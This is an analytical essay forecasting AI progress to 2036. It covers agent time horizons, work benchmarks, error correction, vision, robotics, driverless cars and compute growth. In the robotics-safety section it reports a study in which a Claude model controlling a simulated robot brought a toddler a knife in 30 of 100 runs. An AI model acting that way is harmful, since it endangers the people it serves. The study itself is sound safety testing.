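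An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures do little harm. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", and rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to OpenAI's September report. Even a high success rate on delegated tasks would therefore not show whether agents could decide which tasks to do.

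### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam compares the horizons expected from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The gap is larger for the *AI 2027* scenario, whose horizon is 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

The benchmark figures are estimates based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This kind of conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to find how the horizon grows with the score, then applies that relationship to models that have only a score. For example, suppose the horizon quadruples with every ten points. A model 20 points above one with a three-hour horizon would then have a 48-hour horizon. If the horizon only tripled with every ten points, the estimate would be 27 hours, so a small error in the relationship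 has a large effect on estimates for the strongest models.

For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's conversion gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

Naam considers the objection that ECI may not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the largest ratios, because METR's own 27-hour result is for 50% success, so 26.7 hours at 80% looks much too long. But the gap doesn't depend on ECI. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Errors in METR's human times are also too small to account for the gap, since ErnestScribbler found that they might change horizons by a factor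 of 2.3.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched those to the models behind the internal data. It could explain part of the larger ratios, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has published a different measure, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude produced some of the ratings itself, and nobody can convert the result into a time horizon.

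The last objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that is in another team's system, or to find a pattern that isn't in the data. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. If exactly 20% are, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 58% and 44%. The 80% horizon on those tasks would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, which is still far below three hours.

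Impossible tasks also weaken Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly. Naam bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. But if impossible tasks keep the success rate from rising much above 80%, the 80% horizon can stall while agents continue to improve. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this, and in the rough calculation above it doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's recent trend. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can reliably do at work, but the evidence that real work is falling further behind is weaker.

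### Tasks that people have to judge

OpenAI's figures still mostly cover programming and other technical work. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its staff to score, a task that depends much more on judgment. No program can score these evaluations well, because a good one has to measure something that matters, and researchers may not know whether it does until they have used it for months.

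None of the designs was useful, but the models had improved. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The rating depends on the opinions of a small group of specialists and can't be converted into hours, so it doesn't show how fast models are improving. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

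In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which tests whether they can recognize good reasoning when there is no answer to look up. A model that can't do this will also have trouble choosing the best of its own attempts, which is how AI gets much of its strength in mathematics.

A model that excels at checkable tasks can still do poorly on open-ended ones. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

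Tests in science showed a similar gap a year ago. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions and 25% on open-ended research tasks. The research tasks were probably also harder, so their openness may account for only part of the difference.

### Tests built on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid projects that freelancers have already completed, including architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's, judging by whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

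The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. When the benchmark came out, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them, or about six. The Decoder reports that about eight months later, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% (about 39 projects), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

This is the strongest evidence that progress carries over to work without an automatic score. Success depends on a person's opinion of the finished product, yet the top score rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Some of the gain came from better agent scaffolding, but an employer would benefit from that too. Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six, though not every failure has to come from poor judgment. An agent could choose a good design for a building and then produce a damaged drawing file.

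GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, gives a much more favorable result. It covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks, and in December GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%.

At the end of 2025, AI could match professionals on most tasks in GDPval but almost none in the Remote Labor Index. This is probably mainly because GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and usually require one finished piece of office work, whereas Remote Labor Index projects can require several kinds of file, specialist design software and many more steps. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the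 essential but hard-to-formalize work between tasks. GDPval leaves out most of that work, because someone has already decided what the client needs and collected the material.

### METR's trials with software developers

Another way to test the value of AI is to measure how much time it saves people. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who were working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI (METR, *Progress Report September-November 2025*, 2025). Developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

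METR also ran an agent on real tasks from the trial (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without more work. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or didn't meet the projects' quality standards. A benchmark that used only the automatic tests would have counted the 38% that passed as successes.

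These results are now old. In a later trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, developers from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, while new recruits needed 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered them unreliable because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated AI's benefit. At OpenAI, the bias may be in the opposite direction if researchers mainly delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete.

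The trials are weak evidence about AI in December 2026, since the models have improved greatly. They are better evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The same misjudgment could affect OpenAI's survey, because it asked researchers how much they valued their agents but didn't measure what they would achieve without them.

### How errors add up, and what correcting them changes

Agents can do well on short tasks and badly on long projects simply because a long project offers more chances to fail. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, independently, and never corrects them, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

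Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors. If e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^n

The table keeps the error rate at 1% and changes only how many errors the agent corrects.

| Share of errors corrected | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
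| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that corrects 90% of its errors can do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, and one that corrects 99% can do a task a hundred times as long. Time horizons can therefore grow very quickly even when agents make almost as many mistakes as before. Error correction also helps explain why long software projects with automatic tests have gone so well.

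In ordinary work, an agent often has to rely on its own judgment to check its steps, and it may mistake correct steps for errors. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right before checking, then corrects 90% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 33%, slightly lower than the 37% it would have without checking. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors together catch 99%, but a second check by the same model may not help, because it may miss the same errors.

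How soon the agent finds an error also matters, because an error caught right away takes little work to fix. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematical manuscripts it had released the day before, because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI. If an agent makes a mistake at step 10 and doesn't find it until step 90, it may have to redo 80 steps, and in a business the mistake may already have reached a customer.

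For now, people do much of this correcting. In OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Relying on people works well when an agent needs help a few times a day, but not when someone has to read everything it produces.

The middle version of the forecast leaves little room for uncorrected errors. If a project lasting several months takes 10,000 steps, an agent that makes an error on 1% of them would have to correct about 99.8% of its errors to finish the project 80% of the time. Even with errors on only 0.1% of steps, it would have to correct about 98%. Good tests can catch many of the errors in a programming project. But when planning a new hospital, the agent would have to recognize most of its errors itself, because some come to light only after the building opens.

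## Vision and robotics

The strong version of the forecast requires machines that can see a room about as well as a person and do useful work in it. AI has made much more progress in seeing than in physical work.

### From labelling photographs to generating video

For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in computer vision with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. In the yearly contest based on it, programs learned from 1.2 million photographs and then had to name the main object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. The winner's error rate was about 26% in 2011, 15% in 2012 and below 4% in 2015. A person who practised for the same test got about 5% wrong.

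The large improvement in 2012 came from a neural network that learned which edges, textures and shapes mattered, instead of relying on features people had designed. But a label leaves out most of what a picture shows. A photograph labelled "dog" might show a dog about to knock over a vase.

Current models cut a picture into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers, and process those numbers together with the words of the user's question. This lets the same model read a chart, explain a joke in a cartoon, and describe what happens in a film, which it receives as a series of still frames.

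Other models generate video. During training, they learn to remove random noise that has been added to real clips. To make a new clip, they start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description. In 2016, the best video generators made tiny, blurred clips about a second long. By 2025, Google's Veo 3 could make eight-second clips in high definition, with matching sound.

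### Visual tasks that people find easy

The best models still fail many visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes only questions that people can solve, that have one correct answer, and that a model can't answer from the text alone. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it solved only 65.6% of the questions even with three attempts at each. It did well at telling similar things apart (83.4%) but much worse at grounding, or finding exactly where something is in a picture.

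Models also have trouble locating things precisely in *MarrBench* (2026), a set of 54 classic vision tasks such as finding edges and outlining objects. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.2 out of 100. In one task, the models had to mark two defects on a photographed circuit board. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both found the first, a blob of solder joining two contacts, but missed the second, a wire that was too thin. On images of the retina, a specialized network scored 97.5 and the best general model 18.8. The gap was much smaller in estimating motion, where a specialized program won by 60.3 to 57.4.

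Newer models are improving, at least at answering consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives credit only when a model succeeds in all four attempts. The nine best models scored 83–97% on text tasks and 64–89% on tasks with images. The difference was only 8 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra but 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, also a strong model.

Different models often make the same mistake. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that require noticing what a scene implies, and the models failed on about two-thirds of their first attempts. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Claude Opus 5, another AI model, classified the reasons for failure, so the exact figure depends on its judgment. The result still suggests that asking a second model to check the first would catch fewer visual errors than it would if the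 models' mistakes were unrelated.

### What video models learn

Some researchers think video models could become general tools for vision, much as text models did for language. Just as predicting text teaches a model some arithmetic, predicting video should teach it that objects still exist when hidden, that water flows downhill, and that a pushed cup slides.

The best-known evidence is a September 2025 study of Veo 3 by Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave the model a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the video it generated showed the answer. For a maze, the video should show a marker moving along the correct path. Veo 3 could outline objects, find edges, solve simple mazes and show how to use a tool, although nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes when allowed ten attempts, compared with 14%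 for Veo 2, which was about five months older.

This is good evidence that the skills are general, but it doesn't show that they are reliable. A robot usually can't try ten times and keep the best result. A video can also look right but be physically wrong, for instance if a glass ends up with more water than someone poured into it.

Video can help a robot do new tasks, though not reliably. *Zero-WAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts both future images and robot movements, and takes its instructions from a video of a person doing the task. After training on 43 simulated tasks, it succeeded 47% of the time on seven others. A similar model without the human videos succeeded 17% of the time.

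### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to us because the brain does the hard part without our noticing.

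The other common explanation is a lack of data. People have written down a vast amount of their reasoning, but almost nobody has recorded the muscle commands they used to button a shirt, and most people couldn't describe them. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because companies can pay to make more recordings if data is the main obstacle, but robots may need much better algorithms if the task itself is the main difficulty.

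The paradox is weaker for walking and running, because a simulated robot can fall over millions of times without damage. Handling objects is harder because a hand has to grip and release things that bend, slip, spill or break, and a small error in force can ruin the task.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Most modern robots that handle objects use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. In Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the first of these is Google's RT-2, from 2023. The usual training has five steps:

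1. Developers start with a language model that can already interpret images. It knows what a banana looks like and that people throw away the peel.
2. People operate robots by remote control to carry out tasks. A computer records the camera images, the instruction and the robot's movements many times a second. RT-2 learned from 130,000 such demonstrations.
3. Software turns each movement into numbers, such as how far the gripper should move in each direction, how it should turn, and whether it should close.
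4. The model sees the images and the instruction and predicts the operator's next movement. Training adjusts it to make the operator's actual movement more probable, just as a language model learns to predict the next word.
5. Developers train the model further for a particular robot or job, using new demonstrations or the robot's own attempts.

The first step lets the robot follow instructions its demonstrations didn't cover. In one test, RT-2 moved a banana to the number 3. But the largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second, too slow to catch a cup as it tips over. Later models plan a short series of movements at once, so the robot can keep moving while the model plans the next one.

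Copying people can also leave a robot unable to recover from small errors. If the gripper drifts two centimeters away from where any operator held it, the model has no good example to follow, and its next movement may take it further away. If the chance of a first mistake is e at each of n steps, and a mistake spoils every step after it, the expected number of bad steps is about e × n²/2. With e at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about five bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the robot recovered immediately each time.

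Developers therefore also let robots practise and have people correct them when they go wrong. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that this kind of training roughly halved its model's failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso.

### Why robot data are scarce

*MotorMind* (2026) reports that a robot model's performance depends on which movements its training data cover, and that a new setting or robot often requires new demonstrations.

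Far less data is available for training robots than for training language models. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model in 2024 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, which would take a person about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. One of the largest known robot collections, described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), has more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement, or a little over 11 years. An hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but by this rough measure the text collection is about 7,500 times as large.

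People had also written the text for their own reasons before AI companies collected it, but someone has to make robot data on purpose, usually in real time. Fifty people working full-time could record 100,000 hours in a year, so a collection of that size is not extraordinarily expensive. Matching the amount of text would take 375,000 people working full-time for a year.

Robots may not need that much, because they can combine several kinds of data.

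| Source | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | The exact movements for a particular robot | Every hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's work |
| Simulation | Millions of cheap attempts, with success recorded automatically | Cloth, liquids and friction often behave differently in reality |
| Human video | A huge variety of homes, tools and tasks | It doesn't record forces, and human hands differ from robot hands |
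| Robots at work | Real failures, including rare ones | The robots must already be good enough to use |

More data helps, but a model trained on one of the largest collections available still fails often. Xiaomi's model succeeded on 57.4% of the tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen jobs, which was 10.8 percentage points better than the previous best. The largest gain was on combinations of tasks that it had not seen in training.

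### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The company tested it on production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

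This was a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long each took or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 trials would narrow that range to between about 95% and 97%.

Even a true success rate of 96% might be too low. A robot that picked one bracket every 30 seconds would attempt 960 in an eight-hour shift and get about 38 wrong. That could be acceptable if the robot noticed its errors and tried again, but not if a worker had to walk over to fix each one.

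The trial is better evidence of how quickly a robot can learn a narrow job than of whether it could start work in an unfamiliar factory. 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) reports that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. If these results are typical, companies could soon have robots learn many factory jobs one at a time.

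### Language models at the controls

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, could control robots directly. Nobody outside the company had expected it to be good at this. Until 2026, most roboticists thought a language model would plan a robot's actions and leave the movements to a specialized model.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra used camera images to choose where each hand should go next, and ordinary software worked out how to bend the joints. Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials, or 22%, ahead of all 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed less than 1%. The comparison with the specialized models isn't perfectly even, because only Astra received a written description of each task.

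Astra's successes were very different from those of the specialized models.

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Solve an equation and show the answer | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |

Astra did best on tasks that were mainly hard to understand and worst on tasks that required precise contact with objects. While building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. In another simulated test, models recognized a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a hint to hold the handles, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

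Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows the same split in newer models. It tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep any notes and code it wrote. The model then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

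GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra played every melody on a toy piano, solved every sum on an abacus and fitted every part on a conveyor. Every model walked to its goal every time. But the models did badly at loading a dishwasher and a washing machine, which a six-year-old could do. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

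Speed is another serious limit. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second walk in simulation took 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The researchers paused the simulation during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one.

One solution is to have the language model plan and a faster model control the robot's movements. *VICTR* (2026) tested Astra on two robot arms and found that it planned capably, but physical execution was still the bottleneck. Another solution is to wait for faster language models. Williams quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could eventually handle both planning and movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton is more doubtful, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too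 large to run on board a robot.

### Whether robot progress has sped up

The company Playground combines many robot tests into one index, much as Epoch AI does for general ability. It measures progress by the odds that the best model outscores π0, the leading robot model of October 2024, on the same test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that these odds doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled every five weeks since September 2026. On five tests that the company has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

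Language models account for most of the jump and now hold the top two places. Their robot skills have improved much more than their coding scores would predict. Playground believes AI companies have begun to train them specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results.

The share of tasks completed is easier to interpret than the odds, because a model can become far more likely to beat π0 without becoming good enough to use. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that another year of progress at the pace since September would raise the share to nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 per success. At the slower two-year pace, the share would rise to about a quarter.

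Three months is a very short period for such a projection, and much of the gain came from two models released within eight days of each other. Playground also sells evaluations to robot companies, so it benefits from interest in the field. Even so, in its slower projection, robots complete more than twice as many of the hardest tasks by late 2027.

### Unfamiliar homes and workplaces

Most robot tests take place in simulation or in laboratories with fixed layouts, but a household robot would have to work in an unfamiliar kitchen from its first day. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The demonstration was important, but the company chose the homes and tasks.

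Independent tests of this kind are rare. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) finds that systematic testing under the changes a robot would meet in real use "remains limited". The *RoboDojo* (2026) benchmark adds 18 real-robot tasks to its simulated ones, which lets outsiders compare models fairly, but it controls the layout and lighting to make results repeatable.

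Navigating an unfamiliar building seems to be the easier part. In the simulated tests by the robot company Galbot that included the slow walk, Astra followed spoken-style directions correctly 92% of the time and found a requested object 82% of the time, often after long detours.

Safety in unfamiliar surroundings may be harder. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A household robot can't apply a rule about toddlers and knives unless it recognizes that the person asking is a toddler. The researchers designed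 the situations to provoke failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity, however much money companies spend on them. He mainly criticized the approach, adopted by Tesla and the robot company Figure, of training robots on videos of people at work. Such videos don't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which people constantly use to adjust their grip before anything visibly slips.

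Brooks supports this with an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson. A person picked up a match and lit it in a few seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbled and took about four times as long, despite normal vision and decades of practice.

He also argues that learning from raw data has worked for speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and encode them. Nobody has done the same for touch. Even a million hours of video would contain no touch data, which is the information that matters most.

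In his yearly scorecard of 1 January 2026, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain pathetic compared with human hands beyond 2036. This contradicts the strong version of the forecast. He has not become more optimistic since 2018, when he predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. Brooks has a stake in the question too, since his company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots that don't need hands.

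Robot-learning researchers reasonably reply that people can already do a lot through robots that have no sense of touch. In 2024 Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn at Stanford built a cheap two-armed robot with cameras and no touch sensors. A person operating it could cook a meal, and after about 50 demonstrations of each task it could fry a shrimp or rinse a pan by itself. Sight must therefore supply enough information for such jobs. Johansson's volunteer also lit the match in the end, so touch made the task faster and more reliable but wasn't necessary.

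Companies can also give robots a sense of touch. In October 2025, Figure announced a hand with fingertip sensors that it said could detect a force of three grams. Such sensors address the objection about hardware but not the one about data. The internet has no archive of touch data, so robots would have to collect it themselves.

The results of 2026 fit Brooks's account of what is difficult for robots. Language models can use robot arms to solve equations but not to load a dishwasher, and Constantin (2026) found in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged in Google's July model. These results don't show that a lack of touch is the cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that Astra's failures could come from poor perception or from how the software passed on its commands. In the same simulation, specialized models that work from camera images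 put tubes into a rack 59% of the time, which suggests that some precise work doesn't need touch, although simulated contact is simpler than real contact. Brooks is probably right that the best robot hands of 2036 will be worse than human hands, but they may still be good enough for most housework.

### Driverless cars, from demonstration to service

Driving is the best example of a difficult physical task that AI has taken from demonstration to everyday service. In 2005 a car without a driver completed a 132-mile desert race for the first time. Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its prototypes. The project became the company Waymo, which opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 11 years after the project started.

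Robotaxi services grew slowly at first and then quickly. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025. These are large businesses, but they account for a tiny share of driving. If Waymo's average ride were five miles, its cars would cover about 100 million miles a year, or one in every 30,000 miles Americans drive.

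Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo was studying its own cars, but the analysis was published in a scientific journal, and US companies have to report such crashes to the government.

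Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Americans suffer about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 240 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025.

Waymo's cars still work only in areas the company has mapped and tested, and staff in a remote center advise them in unclear situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped in the road because too many requests for advice reached the center at once. Human drivers handled the dark junctions without special training. One serious accident can also end a program. General Motors closed its robotaxi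 business in 2024, about a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

### Household robots by 2036

Driverless cars took about 11 years to get from the start of Google's project to a first limited service, or 15 years counting from the desert race of 2005. If household robots took as long after the 2025 demonstrations in unfamiliar homes, their first limited service would come around 2036 or 2040. One example can't support a precise date, and there are good reasons to move the estimate both earlier and later.

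Household robots have some advantages over self-driving cars. A dropped plate is much less serious than a crash, and a robot that is unsure can usually stop and wait, unlike a car on a motorway. Robots can also work slowly, since few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon. Their developers start with models that can already interpret instructions and recognize most household objects, which Google's engineers did not have when they began working on self-driving cars in 2009.

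But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, on roads with published rules, while avoiding contact with other objects. A household robot has to handle objects all day, with hands that may have 20 joints each, in homes that aren't standardized. It also has to be reliable over many small actions. If a day's housework takes 500 actions, a robot that gets 99% of them right will fail about five times a day, and one that gets 99.99% right will fail about once every three weeks.

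The cost of a home robot is also harder to justify. A robotaxi can earn fares for most of the day, while a robot in a private home might have two hours of useful work. Hotels, laundries and warehouses will probably use such robots first, for the same reason that Waymo began with a taxi service instead of selling cars.

Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who told *Time* in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. Robots can now do some of the work, though badly and slowly, and outsiders can measure how fast they are improving. It seems more likely than not that by 2036 a robot will be able to tidy rooms, load a dishwasher and handle laundry in most homes, with occasional help from a person watching remotely. Robots are much less likely to be able to rewire an old house by then, because the work is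 varied, hidden behind walls and dangerous to get wrong. They are also much less likely to be able to care for frail patients at night, because a robot that loses its grip could injure someone.

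## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing until 2036

AI has improved as developers have used more computing power to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. Even at fourfold a year, ten more years would multiply it by about a million. The world can't supply that much, so growth in computing power will slow before 2036. The forecast depends on when that growth slows and how much AI can still improve afterwards.

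### What has been growing

More training compute lets developers build larger models and train them on more data, and better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute quadruples in a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows 14-fold. The 3.5 is an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1.9 to 37.

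The rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Input | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for training a leading language model | 5x |
| Cost of training one | 3.5x |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5x |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49x |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6x |
| Spending on compute by Anthropic | 4x |
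| Spending on compute by OpenAI | 3x |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending (a factor of 3.5) and the rest from more compute per dollar (a factor of 1.49), which together give a factor of about 5.2. A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for more compute each time the model works for a long time on an answer.

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms and might finish with a better model. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If they stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless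 developers added chips faster.

### A millionfold increase in chips, electricity and money

Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses the equivalent of one million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. It would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, seven times the roughly 5 × 10^26 used to train Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists.

The table below extends this run at fourfold growth a year. It assumes that an H100 equivalent costs $2 an hour and draws two-thirds of a kilowatt, including its share of cooling. It also assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year and computing power per unit of electricity by 40%.

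| | December 2026 | December 2030 | December 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 1 million | 256 million | 1 trillion |
| Electricity | 0.67 gigawatts | 44 gigawatts | 24,000 gigawatts |
| Cost of the run | $5 billion | $250 billion | $93 trillion |

If this growth continued until 2036, one training run would need about seven times as much electricity as the world uses today and would cost nearly as much as the world economy produces in a year. The cost would pass $100 billion around the start of 2030 and $1 trillion in spring 2032. Errors in the starting figures hardly change this. If the run this projection starts from cost only a tenth as much, those dates would be a little over two years later.

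### Limits on power, chips and data

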